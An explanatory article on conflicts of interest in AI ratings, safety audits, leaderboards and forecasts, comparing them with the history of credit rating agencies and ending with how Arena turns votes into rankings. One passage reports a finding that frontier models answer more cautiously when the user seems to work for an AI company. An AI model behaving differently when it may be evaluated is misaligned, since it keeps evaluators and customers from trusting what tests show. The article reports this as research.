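# Conflicts of interest in commercial AI ratings, risk assessments and forecasts

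## What is sold, who pays, and where conflicts arise

Commercial AI ratings, risk assessments and forecasts are judgements about artificial intelligence that people rely on when they buy, invest, insure or make law. A rater is any organisation that publishes or sells such judgements, whether it ranks models by ability, grades companies on safety, audits their claims or predicts what AI will do next. Developers are the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many raters take developers' money, need their cooperation to do the work, or own something whose value depends on the result. Each of these is a conflict of interest, meaning a stake or dependence that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does.

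Governments and developers both want more of this work. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid many questions about the evaluators' independence. The supply is small. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that the specialist bodies testing the most capable ("frontier") models for safety employ only a few hundred people on that work. (Several of the paper's many authors work for such bodies, and so have a stake in the growth they recommend.)

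### The four products

A capability ranking orders models by how well they perform. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, distinguishes static leaderboards, which score every model on a fixed set of test questions (a benchmark), from arena-type leaderboards, which add up people's votes for the answers they prefer. Researchers, engineers and corporate buyers consult both kinds when they compare models. Investors follow them too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes capital flowing toward high scorers, which makes a high score more valuable. People also bet on the rankings directly. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out according to the Arena leaderboard, the best-known ranking by votes. Trading on the same question for April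 2026 had reached $11.8 million by 19 April, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*.

Stakes like these give developers a reason to influence how benchmarks are designed. In the economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a firm earns a reward R(s) that depends on its benchmark score s, and can spend effort ℓ, at a cost κ(ℓ), on shifting the benchmark's weights toward whatever it does well. The firm does best by increasing this effort until the cost of a little more influence equals the extra reward it brings. It gains more from trying to influence the benchmark when the reward for a good score is higher or the design is easier to influence. This result is theoretical, but it holds even if the rater is honest, as long as the rater listens to the companies it ranks.

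Safety ratings and indices grade companies rather than models, often from public documents, and their readers are mostly journalists, policymakers and the public. A typical example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, and that Anthropic led in five of six areas.

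Audits and evaluations examine a single company or model in more depth, and people use both terms loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring some property of a model or company, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, "verification" for confirming a particular claim, and "audit" for a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records and claims to give others assurance about them. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that does any of this work. Its results often appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests and safeguards, though some system cards do not name the evaluator.

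Insurers want such findings because they have no trusted third-party basis, as Fortune (2026) put it, for judging catastrophic AI risk. Regulators want them too, and several proposals would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify that a developer meets safety standards. In the version Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes, builder, tester and standard-setter are three separate entities, and developers opt in to gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. Whether anyone can yet certify a model as safe is doubtful. The British government's evaluator judged in 2024, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, that the science was too young for it. Two years later there was still no standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep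 up with frontier AI development?*

Forecasts estimate what AI will be able to do, how soon, and how that will affect demand for chips, power or labour. Investment funds and companies subscribe to analysts' forecasts, while governments and the public read free ones from research groups. Prediction markets produce forecasts as a by-product of betting, since the price of a contract serves as a probability. Asterisk (2026) puts trading on the public markets at billions of dollars a month across all subjects.

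### Who pays

AI assessment organisations get most of their funding from developers' fees and philanthropy, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charging developers is known in finance as the issuer-pays model, because companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that grade them. A rater paid this way has reason to go easy on the client, or to agree to a narrow test, to win the next contract. This bias can be unconscious. Where several raters compete, the developer can also engage in rating shopping, which means collecting several assessments and publishing or buying only the most favourable. An IVO market would need to guard against this, since a developer that can choose its verifier can choose a lenient one.

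Under the user-pays model, the people who rely on a rating or forecast buy it, usually by subscription. The rater then earns nothing by flattering a developer, but it has to keep its subscribers. This gives it an incentive to issue judgements that are striking, frequent or supportive of bets its subscribers have already made. It also has a reason to withhold its best findings from non-subscribers.

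A philanthropist's grant tempts a rater to pick questions and conclusions that suit the donor's cause. The rater has a reason to find danger if its donors fear AI, or to avoid finding it if they own shares in AI developers. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the leading non-profit evaluators have close ties to both the industry and charities in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

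Governments face political temptations to make domestic developers look safe, or to spare a ministry embarrassment over a product it has already bought. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain than financial ones, for which disclosure and recusal (standing aside from a case) are established remedies.

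Investors in a rater want it to grow, which tempts the rater to add services that developers will buy and to avoid quarrels with its largest customers. If an investor also owns part of a developer, a harsh grade for that developer can cost the investor money.

Most other payers have only been proposed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund choose and pay the assessors. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and customers in high-risk industries as other possible payers, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence.

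### A conflict is a situation, not a verdict

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, American guidance for doctors and researchers, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For an AI rater, the primary interest is getting the answer right. Secondary interests include revenue, prestige, promotion and loyalty to friends. Rules concentrate on revenue and other financial interests because money is easier to measure, rather than because it corrupts more.

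Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anybody gives way to it, so saying that a rater has one is not an accusation against its staff. People told they have a conflict tend to point to their record, or to say that critics should judge the work and not its funding. The National Academies reply that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that most people affected by a professional judgement cannot assess it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many judgements are also close calls with respectable reasons on each side, and in these a small bias is most useful to a client and hardest to detect.

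A misleading rating does not prove a conflict of interest. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of developers, customers, funders and a regulator in which benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs justified. Developers learned to chase scores, and some scores came to overstate what customers got, although nobody in the simulation had paid for a better grade. The modellers set those weights by hand, so the size of the effect means little, but the result is a reason to look for measurement error before blaming the funding.

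### Five channels

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that US securities rules treat financial, employment and business relationships as impairing a company auditor's independence. For AI, it helps to split financial relationships into fees and shares, and to add access as another category.

Fees create the greatest conflict of interest when one client supplies much of a rater's income, or when payment depends on the result. Over time they can lead to client capture, in which a rater's judgement shifts in favour of the clients whose business it needs. Daily contact can have a similar effect even without a fee. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

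Access dependence is a rater's need for models or information that the rated company can withhold. In financial auditing, mandatory audits and standard terms partly relieve the pressure this creates. AI developers mostly take part by choice and negotiate terms case by case, so evaluators may feel, even without any threat, that a damaging report could lose them access to the next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) applies a sensible test to evaluators' resources, which is whether the provider can take them away at will. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but a technology company's credits for computing or model use as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that test, a rater that refuses every fee, as the non-profit evaluator METR does, can still depend on the companies it judges.

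A rater, its staff or its donors may own part of a developer, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors hired from AI companies often hold stock they cannot yet sell. People at a developer may also own part of a rater. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which set out to sell insurance, audits and certification for AI systems that act on their own, launched with $15 million from backers including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. According to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), one investor put up $10 million of that, and Mann was one of several who supplied the rest. His stake alone is probably too small to influence the company's decisions, but a buyer comparing Anthropic's products with a rival's would still want to know about it.

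An auditor or rater that sells other services to the same client has more to lose by reporting problems honestly. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. AIUC's combination of audits and insurance is less clear-cut. It ties the price and availability of its insurance to the audit result, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). A lenient audit could leave AIUC paying a claim, while a strict one could lose it the sale of a policy. Brundage and colleagues think insurers are well suited to pay auditors because they have an interest in accurate pricing. That may be right, though two of them work for AIUC.

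Conflicts of interest from past and expected jobs are the hardest to eliminate, because so few people can do the work. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, was an early Anthropic employee. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has advised OpenAI, directed AI grants at a philanthropic adviser and co-founded a forecasting institute, as Bak-Coleman recounts. Evaluations need the expertise people gain in such careers, and a rule against them would leave almost nobody qualified. A list of former employers would not reveal conflicts from expected jobs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who, halfway through an assessment, gets an offer from the company under review at four times his salary.

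### Why users can rarely check

Dave and colleagues class benchmark scores as what economists call credence goods, products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. A company choosing a model can run a few trials of its own, but it cannot repeat a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, or inspect the developer's security. Most evaluators have no more access than ordinary users. Those with more usually work under confidential contracts, so readers may not learn whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. When the risk is a rare disaster, a year without one reveals little about whether the assessment was accurate.

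Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found in August 2026 that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be, giving more cautious answers to those who seem to work for AI companies. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but they mean that even an honest evaluator's results may not match what customers get.

Anyone can compare a forecast with the outcome once it is known, but by then subscribers have paid for the forecast and acted on it. A single outcome also proves little, since an event given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. It takes many dated, precisely worded forecasts to tell skill from luck, and a forecaster who predicts the distant future in general terms may never build up such a record.

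### What to ask of a rater

Since users can seldom test the judgement, they have to examine the arrangement behind it. Non-profit raters need the same examination as commercial ones. They compete with them for access, staff and attention, and they show which conflicts remain when the fee is gone. Five questions cover most of the ground:

1. Who pays, and how much of the rater's income comes from that source?
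2. Who chooses the rater? A developer that chooses can shop for a lenient one; a regulator or a common fund has less reason to.
3. Who sees the result, and can the developer delay, edit or bury it?
4. What else does the rater sell or own? The same question applies to its staff, investors and donors.
5. What happens after an unfavourable finding? If the developer can end the contract, withdraw access or hire somebody else next time, the rater knows this before it starts.

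## Credit rating agencies: what happened when the rated party paid

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, which are tradable loans that companies and governments use to raise money. They express the estimate as a grade. The best-known scale runs from AAA for the safest bonds to D for those in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch held roughly 40%, 40% and 15% of the market, according to *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013). Investors paid for these grades for about sixty years. Then, within about four years, the two largest agencies began charging the borrowers, known as issuers. Economists have therefore been able to compare ratings from before and after the change, which nobody can yet do for AI.

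### From investors' manuals to issuers' fees

In April 1909 John Moody published a manual of American railroad bonds that graded the quality of each one with a single symbol. No regulator required investors to consult the book, but they bought it because they found it useful. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that the grades moved bond yields (the return buyers demand for lending) and reduced better-informed traders' advantage over others. Poor's began issuing ratings in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard Statistics merged in 1941.

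Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed for corporate bonds in July 1974. Jeon and Lovo partly attribute the change to photocopiers. Once fast machines were common, investors could copy the ratings from someone else's book, so subscriptions became harder to sell.

Issuers had a reason to pay. From 1936 the regulator of American national banks allowed them to buy only bonds rated "investment grade", today BBB– or better, in at least two rating manuals. A company with a lower grade, or no grade, had fewer possible buyers for its bonds. The biggest increase in demand for ratings due to regulation came after the switch to charging issuers, so it cannot have caused the switch. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of agencies it officially recognised. Rules for money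 market funds, insurers and international banks later did much the same. The SEC recognised the three incumbents at once but only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and those four all disappeared in mergers.

These rules made a high grade valuable whether or not it was accurate. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy described the agencies as selling "regulatory licences". This fits what happened after 2008, when they lost much of their credibility but kept their market. An IVO whose certificate gave a developer legal protection would be selling something similar.

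The fee for rating a new long-term corporate bond is typically 4 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million issue. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, told Congress in 2008 that issuers paid two fees. The first was for a consultation, in which the agency explained its model and indicated the likely rating. The issuer paid the second only if it wanted the rating published; otherwise, investors never heard about it.

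A rating agency had thousands of corporate bond clients and could risk displeasing one, but it had only a handful of clients for mortgage-linked securities. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an SEC sample of subprime mortgage deals in which 12 arrangers, mostly banks, accounted for 80% of the business.

### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

Rating shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves BBB. Three agencies assess it, and because their assessments vary randomly, one arrives at BBB–, one at BBB and one at BBB+. The issuer publishes only the BBB+, which is one step higher than the bond deserves.

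If every issuer does this, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average published rating is too high by the expected value of the largest of three errors:

E[max(e₁, e₂, e₃)] = 3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85 notches

The overstatement grows with the number of agencies the issuer consults, and in direct proportion to the size of their errors:

| Agencies consulted | Average overstatement, error of 1 notch | Average overstatement, error of 2 notches |
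|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

With three agencies, seven in eight published ratings are too high, because the highest of the three is too low only when all three are. The published ratings also vary less than any one agency's (a standard deviation of about 0.75 notches instead of 1), so they look more reliable than they are. Agencies that share data and methods make similar mistakes, so there is less to gain from shopping among them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement with three agencies falls to about 0.6 notches. A developer that privately tests several variants of a model on a leaderboard and publishes the best score benefits in the same way.

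An investor who knew that three agencies had looked at a deal could subtract 0.85 to correct for ratings shopping. But Brian Clarkson, a president of Moody's rating business, acknowledged that there was plenty of shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired.

In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp built a model on this mechanism to explain why, if payment corrupts ratings, the problem took thirty years to appear. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis.

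Their model assumes that each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, that the issuer sees the forecasts before choosing which to publish, and that some investors do not correct for this selection. Competent agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains almost nothing by shopping for the highest rating. Their estimates of a complicated security vary more, and the highest is further from the true value. Ratings can therefore become inflated as assets grow more complex, even if fees, laws and honesty stay the same. By the same reasoning, assessments of dangerous AI capabilities are good candidates for shopping, because they are difficult and evaluators use different methods.

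### When the rater shades its own rating

In Bolton and colleagues' model, the agency can lie. An investment is good or bad with equal probability. A good one never defaults, while a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency receives a private signal of which it is, correct with probability *e*. The issuer pays a fee *φ* only if it chooses to publish the rating. A share *α* of investors take ratings at face value, and the rest are sophisticated and understand these incentives. If the agency knowingly overrates an investment that then defaults, investors ignore the agency from then on, and it loses future profits worth *ρ*.

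Consider an agency whose signal is bad. If it reports this truthfully it earns nothing, since no issuer pays to publish a bad rating. If it reports "good" it earns the fee, and investors catch it only if the investment really is bad (probability *e*) and then defaults (probability *p*). So the agency inflates the rating whenever

φ > e · p · ρ

In an illustrative case, an agency earns a $100,000 fee, its signal is right 90% of the time, and a bad bond defaults 10% of the time. The agency has a 9% chance of getting caught if it inflates a rating, so it stays honest only if it has more than about $1.1 million of future profit to lose. In a boom, when perhaps 2% of bad bonds default, that figure rises to $5.6 million. Ratings should therefore be least reliable in good times. Bolton and colleagues cite work by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, which found that mortgage ratings were least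 accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

The agency also chooses its fee. It can charge more when there are more trusting investors, because an issuer with a good rating can sell them more at a higher price. With a single agency, the condition for inflating becomes

2αV_G − V_0 > e · p · ρ

where V_G is the net value a trusting investor sees in each of the two units they buy after a good rating, and V_0 is the net value of the single unit that investors would buy with no rating at all.

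In this model, a second rating agency helps the market only if it leads agencies to rate honestly when a single agency would inflate. This can happen because a second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first, so it brings a smaller fee and gives agencies less reason to inflate. If agencies would be honest either way, one serves the market better than two, because two give the issuer two chances at a good rating to show to trusting investors. If agencies inflate, the market would be better off with none, whether there is one or two. The best result comes from requiring the issuer to buy both ratings whatever they turn out to be, which prevents shopping for ratings and removes the reward for inflating them.

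The model's most doubtful assumption is that investors know for certain after a default whether the agency lied. Bolton and colleagues admit this is somewhat extreme. In practice, an agency can nearly always say it made an honest mistake, so its reputation is at less risk than the formula implies.

Agencies usually answer complaints about their fees by pointing to their reputations. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this defence in a theoretical model. Investors in the model do not know whether an agency is committed to telling the truth or is honest only when that is profitable. They judge the agency by its record, and a better record allows it to charge more for a high rating. A project with a low rating does not go ahead and brings no fee. An opportunistic agency therefore has a reason to build a good reputation and then use it to sell high ratings to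 bad projects.

Reputation keeps such an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates every rating. Mathis and colleagues show that the share of subprime mortgage securities with an AAA rating rose over eight years, other things being equal. Their theory predicts this rise, but over-optimism about house prices would have had the same effect.

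Damage to an agency's reputation may not restore discipline either. S&P lost access to a large part of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities after a procedural mistake. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with its rivals' ratings of the same deals. They found that S&P became more lenient than the others and recovered some of its business. Investors presumably wanted more care after the mistake, but issuers chose the rater. New entrants can face similar pressure. In a model by Jeon and Lovo, an agency that has to establish a reputation within a limited time cannot credibly promise truthful ratings.

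### What ratings did when payment or competition changed

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond safety would not explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

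The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It lowered yields by roughly 10 basis points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. At today's typical fee of 4 to 5 basis points, one year's saving would pay for the rating twice. Jiang and colleagues reported in the published version that S&P's ratings rose only where it could expect a higher fee or where the bond was of lower credit quality, so the issuer had more to gain.

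That looks like a conflict of interest at work, but Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with Moody's and not with defaults, so their results don't show whether the higher ratings were too high. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) measured accuracy and found that after Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. On this reading, S&P had previously been too strict, and closer contact with issuers gave it better information. That doesn't easily explain why the increases were concentrated in bonds with high fees. It fits better with their concentration in weaker bonds, where private information should help most. Charging issuers could easily have both biased S&P's ratings and improved its information.

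The evidence on competition is also mixed. For decades, Moody's and S&P issued most American corporate bond ratings, until Fitch became a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch's presence grew, the two incumbents' ratings rose, matched market yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. The last two results matter most, because ratings that had risen for good reasons should not have become less informative.

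But Fitch did not win its business at random. If it grew fastest in industries whose finances were already changing, its growth would coincide with worse ratings without having caused them. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect with this problem in mind. It remains in dispute whether competition was to blame. Jeon and Lovo also cite a counterexample. When S&P started rating insurers, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best, which had been the only rater in that market.

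### The mortgage securities of 2007 and 2008

The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank pooled debts such as subprime mortgages, or securities made from them, and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, and the top one lost money only after all the others had been wiped out. This allowed banks to create AAA securities from risky debts. Roughly 60% of structured products worldwide had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

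The share of a CDO that was rated AAA depended partly on judgement. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between January 1997 and December 2007. They found that the AAA tranches a leading agency approved were on average 12.1% larger than the agency's own model implied.

Griffin and Tang found that the likely good reasons for an agency to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or better collateral, explained little of the adjustments. The largest adjustments went to CDOs for which the model supported only a small AAA tranche, and these CDOs later suffered the most severe downgrades. The final ratings were less accurate than the model's raw output, when they should have been more accurate if analysts were adding knowledge that the model lacked.

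*Rating Shopping or Catering?* examined how Moody's and S&P responded to each other. AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what would be expected if issuers had simply bought the more generous rating. The two agencies often disagreed about how likely the underlying loans were to default together, yet usually approved AAA tranches of the same size. Each also adjusted its ratings further upward when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. This is better described as catering than shopping, because the agency moves towards what the issuer could get elsewhere, and the issuer may never have to reject a rating.

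*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, contains some evidence for shopping as well. Tranches with a rating from S&P alone were more likely to suffer a downgrade than tranches with a rating from Moody's or Fitch. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping of this kind cannot account for most of the damage. (The two results are not as contradictory as they look, since one concerns defaults among AAA tranches and the other downgrades among tranches of all grades.)

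Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on statistical models that did not allow for many borrowers defaulting at once. In 2007, Fitch's model assumed that house prices would keep rising and, according to research that Jeon and Lovo cite, would have broken down if prices had fallen by 2%. Thousands of CDOs had nearly the same structure, so the same mistake affected all of them, and Moody's alone downgraded 36,346 tranches.

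It is hard to say how much of this was bias and how much was error, partly because they reinforced each other. An agency that earned a large fee from each new CDO had little reason to search for the flaw in a model that made CDOs look safe. The conflict could distort a rating without anyone falsifying it, because leaving a convenient assumption unquestioned was enough. But an agency paid by investors might well have expected house prices to keep rising too, as many investors did.

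### What the fee also bought

If the only effect of issuers paying for ratings were to make them more flattering, agencies paid by investors should be better at spotting trouble. Huang, Kraft and Wang tested this by comparing S&P, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay. They collected 177 cases of accounting fraud from SEC enforcement records and settled shareholder lawsuits between 1999 and 2018, all at companies that both agencies rated.

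S&P's first negative action came on average 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's. S&P began downgrading fraudulent companies up to a year before the fraud became public, and Egan-Jones about two quarters before. Adding S&P's warnings to a statistical model that predicted fraud from standard financial signals increased the share of companies the model classified correctly by 2.5%, compared with about 1% for Egan-Jones's. Adding Egan-Jones's warnings also made the model miss slightly more frauds.

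Huang and Wang attribute S&P's lead to private information. Companies that pay for a rating show the agency their budgets, forecasts and loan contracts under confidentiality agreements. Analysts also visit the company and meet its executives, who may seem evasive when asked about fraud. Egan-Jones relied mainly on public documents.

The gains are small, and the model they improved classified only 54% of companies correctly. Fraud is also an unusual test, because an agency that misses one looks foolish whoever pays it, whereas an agency that gives a CDO slightly too large an AAA tranche can defend the decision for years. Private access did not always help S&P, which, like Moody's and Fitch, rated Enron investment grade until a few days before the company's bankruptcy in 2001. Still, the study compares two ways of paying for ratings of the same companies, and the conflicted rater did better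 on early warning. This is relevant to AI because developers also control what a rater sees. Huang and Wang suggest giving every agency some of the private information, under controlled conditions, so that the agencies issuers pay are not the only ones to have it.

Who pays may also change what a rating measures. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which investors pay for as much information as possible about a company's underlying value, because they can trade on it. Companies pay for ratings that combine this with information about how hard their managers are working. Such ratings affect the share price and so give managers a stronger incentive to work. In this model, an issuer-paid rating can be useful even if investors would have chosen a different one.

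Cole and Cooley go further in *Rating Agencies* (2014), arguing that critics should blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than issuers' payments. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound, apart from some distortion because issuers can hide grades they dislike. A bank that holds AAA securities may need less capital, so it wants the AAA label even if it doubts the grade. This explains well why buyers tolerated inflated ratings, but not why S&P's ratings rose in 1974 mainly where fees were high. The two causes are also compatible, since regulation created demand for high grades and the payment system gave the agencies a reason to supply them.

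### The reforms and their results

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main agencies that issuers of mortgage securities would pay for the initial analysis whatever its result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reward for a high rating. Issuers can still shop for ratings by suppressing grades they dislike, and preventing that in the model also requires automatic disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. But an agency that gets the same fee for careful and careless work may do careless work, so Bolton and colleagues recommend that a regulator also check the agencies' methods.

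Since 2010, SEC Rule 17g-5 has required the arranger of a structured product to give other recognised agencies access to the information it gives the agency it hires. An agency that wasn't hired could then publish its own rating and expose an inflated one. But nobody pays it to do so, and a harsh rating would hurt its chances of being hired for the arranger's next deal. There is little evidence that the rule made ratings more accurate.

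In 2013 the European Union introduced a rotation rule for re-securitisations, which are securities made from other securitised debt. An agency may rate new re-securitisations based on one originator's assets for only four years. An agency that will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it. Re-securitisations are a small part of the market and had shrunk drastically after the crisis, so the rule has had little chance to show results. It also does not stop an issuer from choosing a lenient successor.

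The evidence for legal liability is somewhat better. American agencies had won most lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue them and for the government to penalise them. Huang and Wang found that S&P became better at detecting fraud after 2008, while Egan-Jones did not, and they attribute this to the greater liability. That may be right, but S&P had other reasons to improve, including the recent damage to its reputation.

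Liability can also make raters too harsh, because few people sue over a rating that was too low. It can drive raters away, too. When the Dodd-Frank Act removed one of the agencies' legal exemptions in July 2010, they refused to let issuers include their ratings in offering documents for asset-backed securities. The SEC had to waive its requirement that these documents include ratings so that the market could keep working.

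The most ambitious proposal came from Al Franken, then a senator for Minnesota. Under his plan, an issuer of a structured product would still pay for its first rating, but a board set up by the SEC would choose the agency. Agencies would have no reason to flatter issuers to get work, and small agencies could build a record without first winning clients. Issuers could still choose agencies for additional ratings. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told the SEC to study the problem and adopt an assignment system, using Franken's version unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not create the board. Assignment therefore remains untested in finance, although the Indian state of Gujarat has tried it with environmental auditors. Mathis and colleagues had already proposed a similar separation between issuers and agencies, which they call "platform-pays", and Koivula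 and Tlaie suggest a similar arrangement for AI assessments, paid for from a common fund.

Dodd-Frank also told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. This weakened the regulatory licence, but issuers still need ratings because private contracts and investment funds' own guidelines refer to them. The SEC recognised seven new agencies between 2003 and 2008, but the big three stayed dominant. Coffee (2010) argued that reformers could not remove the conflicts piece by piece, and that one of the real options was to make investors pay again. That would bring back the problem of free copying. Raters could also lose the private access that helped S&P, unless issuers had to share information with every agency.

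### Bonds default, and investors can count the defaults

Economists can argue about credit ratings in this much detail because thousands of bonds are either repaid or default every year. Several agencies grade the same bond on nearly the same scale, and the bond's market price reflects the judgment of people with money at stake. Each of the main studies above depends on at least one of these facts. So does reputation, which in Jeon and Lovo's account rises or falls as investors compare an agency's ratings with actual defaults.

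Safety ratings of AI have almost none of this. Suppose a rater certifies that a model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. Confirming with 95% confidence that the rater's certificates are accurate would take about 3,000 years of model use without a catastrophe, such as 50 certified models observed for 60 years each. Developers replace their models far sooner than that. There is also no agreed measure of the harm. If criminals use a model in an attack they could have carried out more slowly without it, people will disagree about whether the model failed, a kind of dispute that doesn't arise with bonds.

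Suppose a rater charges $100,000, its signal is right 90% of the time, and the harm occurs with probability 0.1%. Under the formula from *The Credit Ratings Game*, honesty is the more profitable choice only if the rater has more than $110 million of future profit at stake. Few AI evaluators are worth that much. After a disaster, it would also be hard to establish what the rater had known.

Rare harms also distort the incentives of raters who take no money from developers. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Beatriz Mariano in which an agency cares only about looking well informed. When default is very unlikely, the agency ignores its own evidence and gives the rating everyone expects, because that rating is most likely to match the outcome. A safety rater in this position would call nearly every AI model low-risk, and its record would look excellent for years.

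## Leaderboards that sell tests to the companies they rank: Arena and Artificial Analysis

Rankings of AI models by ability have far more data behind them than safety ratings do. Visitors to the leaderboard run by Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, cast 50 million votes between May 2025 and January 2026, according to the company's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. Another company, Artificial Analysis, runs standard tests itself and combines the results into an index.

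Arena and Artificial Analysis publish their rankings for free and sell private tests to the developers they rank. Neither sells a place in its ranking, but paying developers could still gain an advantage, such as more attempts, more data about what voters like, or a say in which tests count.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, activity in other parts of the site, where visitors can see which model they are using, does not count toward the ranking.

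The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. It gives each AI model *i* a strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into points. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

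Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 contests, and B to C in 75 of 100, with no ties. A is 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, so A is 4.5 times as strong as C. If C has 1,000 points, B has 1,191 and A has 1,261. The method predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, although voters have never compared the two.

Now suppose voters do compare A and C, and A wins only 70 of 100 votes. The best-fitting scores become 1,188 for A and 1,150 for B. A's lead over B has roughly halved, although nobody has cast another vote between them. Arena influences the ranking without grading any answers, because it decides which models to compare, how often to compare them and when to retire them.

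The votes also measure what visitors like, which may not be what a buyer needs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better.

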